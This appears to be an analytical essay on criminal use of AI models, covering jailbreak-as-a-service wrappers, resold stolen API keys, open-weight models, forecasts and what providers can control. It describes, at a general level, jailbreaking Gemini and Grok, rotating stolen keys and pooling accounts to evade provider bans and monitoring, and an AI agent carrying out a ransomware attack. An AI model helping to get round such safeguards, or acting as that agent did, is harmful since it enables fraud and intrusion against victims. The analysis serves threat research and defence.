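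Without a provider's confirmation, researchers need at least some clues from outside the chatbot. The security firm ThreatDown investigated Kriminal, a service whose seller denied that it was a jailbreak around someone else's API. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (August 2026) reported that the site's code listed Grok as the main model and that the chatbot separately identified itself as Grok 4. The code is the better clue, because a seller who denies running a wrapper has little reason to plant another company's name there. The code also listed Claude, but the chatbot's answers did not support this as they had for Grok, and ThreatDown could not establish how the seller had obtained access to it.

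## Why criminals resell access, and what that means for misuse

Xanthorox and Kriminal both depended on other companies' models. Researchers have found the same of almost every product whose backend they have identified. Ciancaglini and Sancho had already offered an economic explanation for this in May 2024.

Trend Micro's researchers proposed three rules of criminal business. Criminals want the most money for the least effort and the least risk of prison. They therefore adopt a new technology only if it pays better than what they already have. They also prefer small changes to large ones, because anything unfamiliar adds risk. The researchers argued that training a new model from scratch fits all three rules poorly, because it takes a lot of computing power and skilled labor. Jailbreaking an existing model is much simpler, and it still worked.

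The argument also depends on the premise that a jailbroken commercial model is better than anything criminals could run themselves. Ciancaglini and Sancho left this unstated in 2024 but made it explicit in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, their review of 2025. They wrote that no uncensored model available for download was as powerful as the Gemini model behind Xanthorox, though they did not report a test.

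### Weak points in the argument

Criminals fear getting caught, but that doesn't explain why they resell access. Running an open-weight model at home is less risky than using a wrapper, because it sends nothing to a provider and doesn't require trusting an anonymous seller. Convenience or quality must therefore explain why anyone pays for a wrapper. The three rules are also loose enough to fit almost any outcome. If criminals had rushed to fine-tune their own models, an observer could have attributed that to wanting an easy life too.

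The cost argument compares reselling access with the most expensive alternative, training a model from the start. Fine-tuning an existing model is far cheaper, and WormGPT's developer said he had built on GPT-J. Ciancaglini and Sancho acknowledged that fine-tuning was becoming affordable on ordinary hardware and that open models were improving, which made a "WormGPT 2.0" more and more possible. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already offered more than 6,700 LLMs.

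Criminals may still have had little reason to do the work, because other people publish uncensored models for free. FreedomGPT, one of the services that Lin and colleagues tested, ran on an uncensored version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Trend Micro's contrast between training and jailbreaking leaves out such products, which are neither custom criminal models nor jailbreaks of commercial ones.

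The narrower claim that few criminals can build their own strong model has better support. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected only "highly capable state actors" to have the resources to build their own offensive models, and everyone else to use existing ones.

Whether commercial models are better depends on the task. A phishing email does not require the best model available. The case for commercial models was stronger for hacking until 2026, when the security company XBOW tested a group of cheaper models that included the open-weight GLM-5.2. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models of this class had struggled six months earlier to complete moderately complex tasks on their own, but could mostly do so by August. The best models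 were still more capable on individual tasks, but the cheaper ones cost so little that an attacker could run them many times. Several models in the group, such as xAI's Grok 4.5, are commercial, so XBOW's results show that the gap between commercial and open-weight models has narrowed, but not that it has closed.

The premise that jailbreaks keep working has held up well, but it also means that criminals can jailbreak models themselves instead of buying a service. One man did so in a case that Trend Micro's research arm, now called TrendAI, named "Patriot Bait". In May 2026 its researchers found the exposed server of a Russian speaker who posed as an American veteran on Telegram and tried to defraud his followers with cryptocurrency schemes. TrendAI's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes how he jailbroke Google's Gemini and used it to write posts, manage servers and guess passwords.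 The researchers call him "low-skilled", so an ordinary offender could jailbreak a model without a paid service.

His returns seem to have been modest. He cracked 29 administrator accounts on WordPress websites, got into at least one company and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet, but a token he promoted brought in no meaningful money. TrendAI also lists his roughly 17,000 Telegram subscribers among the results of jailbreaking Gemini, but he opened the channel in February 2021 and began using AI for it only in September 2025.

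He did need access from other people. He had 73 Gemini API keys, probably stolen, and rotated them to keep his costs near zero. This fits SlashNext's conclusion about the value of anonymity, since a free jailbreak was easier to find than an account that somebody else paid for and that did not lead back to the user.

### The trade in access since 2024

In their review of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho found that jailbreak-as-a-service was still the dominant approach. They saw no homegrown models running on criminals' own infrastructure. They wrote that a handful of established sellers had replaced the earlier stream of short-lived brands, but gave no counts of sellers or customers. Xanthorox was the only criminal chatbot they described examining in detail.

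Trend Micro's researchers also found a website using WormGPT's name whose operators claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors for an "unconstrained" model. The researchers doubted the figure and thought it might be another deception. If the claim is true, this could be the serious attempt they had been watching for since 2023.

KawaiiGPT, a free wrapper, shows how hard the categories have become to apply. It used Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi-K2, all of which Trend Micro calls commercial models. But DeepSeek's models can also be downloaded, so a wrapper can reach one through DeepSeek, through another company's servers or on the seller's own machine. Only the last option puts the seller outside every provider's control.

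Google Threat Intelligence Group agreed with Trend Micro in February 2026, writing that attackers "struggle to develop custom models" and rely on mature ones such as Gemini. Its only example, Xanthorox, shows that criminals rely on existing models, but not that they have tried and failed to build their own. Google also described a thriving black market in stolen API keys, many of them taken from poorly secured open-source software for managing access to AI models.

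By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a more professional trade, in which attackers used software that pools many accounts behind a single connection and scripts that automatically open new accounts and exploit free trials. The named users were two groups linked to China, UNC6201 and UNC5673, and much of the software is public. The findings therefore show more about state-linked hackers than about what ordinary criminals buy.

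Stolen access is cheap for buyers because the victim pays for it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reported that victims had received fraudulent cloud bills for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Antipov's *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (2026) described a case in which hackers sold unlimited AI access for $60 while their victim received a bill for almost $1 million.

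A seller who pays nothing for a model can charge less than a criminal would pay to run one, even if fine-tuning were free. This explains reselling better than the cost of training does. However, thieves can also use a victim's money to stop depending on the providers. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the Financial Times that intruders were running their own models on companies' cloud servers, according to 龙 in *黑客盯上AI“金矿*.

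By late 2026 open models had become a serious alternative to resold access. In the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three officials wrote that attackers could now work quickly, persistently and at low cost because of automated hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Johnson quoted this phrase in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The officials did not say whether open models or resellers were more common.

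Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told Johnson that many groups were getting good enough results from older open models, whose safeguards were "easy to overcome". In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, someone gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a vulnerability. Attackers like these may no longer find a commercial model's higher quality worth the trouble of getting access to it.

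### The 12-to-24-month forecast

Ciancaglini and Sancho ended their May 2024 report by predicting that disruptive attacks using generative AI, though already possible, would "probably not see widespread adoption for another 12 to 24 months", or until some point between May 2025 and May 2026. They did not define "disruptive" or "widespread", so the forecast is hard to score exactly.

The delay Trend Micro predicted did occur. By the end of 2025, it had seen several malicious programs that used an AI model to write code during an attack, but it considered the technique unreliable and expected "incremental" change in 2026. As of February 2026, Google had seen no breakthrough by criminals in developing AI tools.

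In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. The criminals had planned to use it on a mass scale, but Google thought its discovery of the exploit might have prevented this.

In an attack named JadePuffer, an AI agent carried out a ransomware operation. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), the agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and continued. But it may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and it did not encrypt the victim's data in a recoverable way. A victim who paid might have sent the money to an address no one controlled and still not recovered the data.

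The wider increase came later. On September 22, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On November 3, Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts were still waiting for a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC officials said they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. These statements can all be true if such attacks grew from a low base, or if victims' reports took weeks to arrive.

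September 2026 was 28 months after the forecast. If the NCSC's "marked rise" is what Ciancaglini and Sancho meant, they were right that it would take time, but it came slightly later than they expected. It may not be quite what they meant, because although some victims suffered outages or compromised systems, attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. An earlier NCSC assessment had judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely in the period to 2027, and the November statement does not contradict it.

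The change happened in a way that fits Trend Micro's rules well. Attackers adopted security-testing frameworks that others had built, such as Artex, once they could combine them with cheap models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, also quoted the officials as writing that these tools "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. Attackers gained speed and low cost, as one would expect of people looking for an easy life.

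### What providers can and cannot control

Criminals who depend on commercial models can suddenly lose access to them. Google disabled all the accounts and projects that it had linked to Xanthorox. A provider can also shut down a criminal product unintentionally. DarkGPT, WolfGPT and Evil-GPT stopped working when OpenAI retired several old models in January 2024.

In their review of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho argued that this dependence would also limit malware that calls a commercial model, because the provider could disable the malware by revoking its API key. They recognized that attackers might respond by sending new keys to infected devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group later found that PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that uses Gemini, was built to receive new keys this way.

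Resellers have adapted to bans as well. 龙 reported that underground markets were selling access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at discounts of up to 97 percent. Some sellers promised free replacement credentials if the provider closed the first account. The man behind Patriot Bait could have lost several of his 73 keys and kept working. Revoking keys still slows attackers down, but it works best against a product with few accounts and no quick way to get more.

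Closing an account also does not identify the person using it, especially when the key is stolen. Pooling software can mix many people's requests, which makes it harder for a provider to notice one person's suspicious pattern. Google suggests that providers look for network traces of the pooling services, since these may be easier to recognize than any individual user.

Each provider can see only the misuse of its own models. Google could close Xanthorox's Gemini accounts, but not its accounts with other companies. Google also did not believe that the criminals behind the zero-day exploit had used Gemini, so it had to infer the use of AI from the style of their code. If they used another company's commercial model, only that company could have seen their requests. No company could have seen them if the criminals ran an open-weight model themselves.

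Weak safeguards at one company therefore affect everyone. A wrapper that connects to several models can send a request to whichever one will answer it, so a strict provider's refusal may only redirect the request to a more lenient provider. A provider that detects a reseller can help by sharing what it knows, as Trend Micro did when it sent Google its findings on Xanthorox.

Resellers also benefit when commercial models improve, because they can offer a newer model by changing which one their software calls, without training anything. Better safeguards can spread the same way, because a jailbreak that stops working on a commercial model stops working for all the wrappers that rely on it.

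Providers lose this control when criminals run open-weight models on their own machines. The developer has no account to close and cannot withdraw a downloaded copy or force its user to install a safer version. If another company hosts the model, that company can still cut the user off. For example, LameHug, malware that Ukrainian officials reported in July 2025, sent its requests to a model hosted on Hugging Face.

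When an attacker runs a model on their own machine, the remaining defenses are mostly at the target. The NCSC's findings are fairly encouraging, because the new hacking frameworks make so much noise on a network that defenders can easily detect them for now. But the agency warned that future versions might be stealthier.

### Why scams do not show that criminals rarely use AI

Criminals may make considerable use of AI even if many criminal GPTs are fraudulent. Adverts show only the trade in ready-made products, which probably appeal most to people who cannot jailbreak a model or set one up themselves. These buyers are also the easiest to cheat. Someone who can jailbreak Gemini without help or download an uncensored model has no need for a criminal GPT, so the share of these products that are scams does not reflect that person's use of AI.

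Many criminal tasks do not need a jailbreak. In May 2024 Ciancaglini and Sancho described spam toolkits with ChatGPT built into the email editor. They considered translation one of the most disruptive uses, because it let criminal groups target people whose languages they did not speak. A request to translate a polite business email would rarely look suspicious. Google found the same difficulty with HONESTCUE, malware that prompted Gemini for code that seemed harmless out of context.

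Scams show that sellers expect to find buyers, and the payments to WormGPT's addresses suggest that some people were willing to spend money, but neither can show how many criminals use AI successfully. Providers' records and investigations of real attacks are better evidence, though providers cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, and a well-written phishing email may carry no trace of the model that wrote it. Any survey of criminal GPTs would also miss the attacks behind the NCSC's warning, because the attackers used frameworks designed for legitimate security testing.
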